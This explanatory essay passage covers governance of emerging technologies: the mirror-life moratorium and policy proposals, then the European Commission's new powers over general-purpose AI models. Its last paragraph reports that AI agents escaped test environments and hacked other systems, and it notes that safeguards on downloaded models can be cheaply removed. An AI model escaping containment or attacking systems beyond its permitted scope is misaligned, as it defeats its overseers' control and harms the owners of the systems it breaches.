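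Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, an international group of scientists published a technical report and an article in *Science* that called for a moratorium and a public debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves and had decided to stop, The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. They knew of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria. Five years earlier, the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million for work on mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

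The warning came unusually early. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. No industry depends on it, so it is at the stage when Collingridge expected a technology to be easy to control but poorly understood. The scientists who gave the warning could not test the danger safely, but they could work out a good deal about it from existing knowledge of immune systems and ecology.

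*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments must act before the first organism exists, because containing it afterwards might be impossible. Neither Wildavsky's trial and error nor a speed limit that allows small trials would work here, because even a few escaped bacteria could multiply. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise not to make mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. They also want the country to work openly with China, since secrecy could start a competition to create mirror life.

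Scientists disagree about which mirror-life research to stop, and *Mirror Life* (2025) reports a debate on the question in *Nature* that September, shortly before meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies. Mirror versions of single molecules cannot reproduce, and some could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. BBC Science Focus explains the worry that someone could eventually combine their work with research on mirror molecules to make a mirror cell.

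Scientists have sacrificed little so far under the moratorium on mirror life. They gave up grants and an interesting problem, but no product, and they could not have made the organism soon anyway. Maas found that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took many steps to build and none of the early steps was profitable. Mirror life takes many steps, but drug companies may well pay for some of them. The moratorium will be much harder to maintain if a small laboratory becomes able to make a mirror cell in a year or two.

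### The European Commission's powers over AI

The European Union is trying to control a technology that companies already sell and more than a billion people use. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

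The Commission meets one of Sandberg's conditions well, because a single authority can decide for a large, rich market that AI companies want to sell to. Like the steamboat law of 1852, its rules can keep an unsafe product from paying customers. The Commission can do this without a treaty, even when the makers are based outside Europe.

It has much less power over what companies build. Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide what to develop, how fast, and when to release it, while states have power over markets and infrastructure. A company could train a dangerous model in the United States and never offer it in Europe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that very little can prevent a model from spreading once its developer publishes it for anyone to download. People can also cheaply remove the model's safeguards. A regulator could fine the developer, but it could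 not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

Investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may soon test how far the Commission's powers extend. Both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. But according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including tests of this kind. If they are right, the Commission could keep a finished model off the European market but would have little power over the experiments in which the model might first escape.
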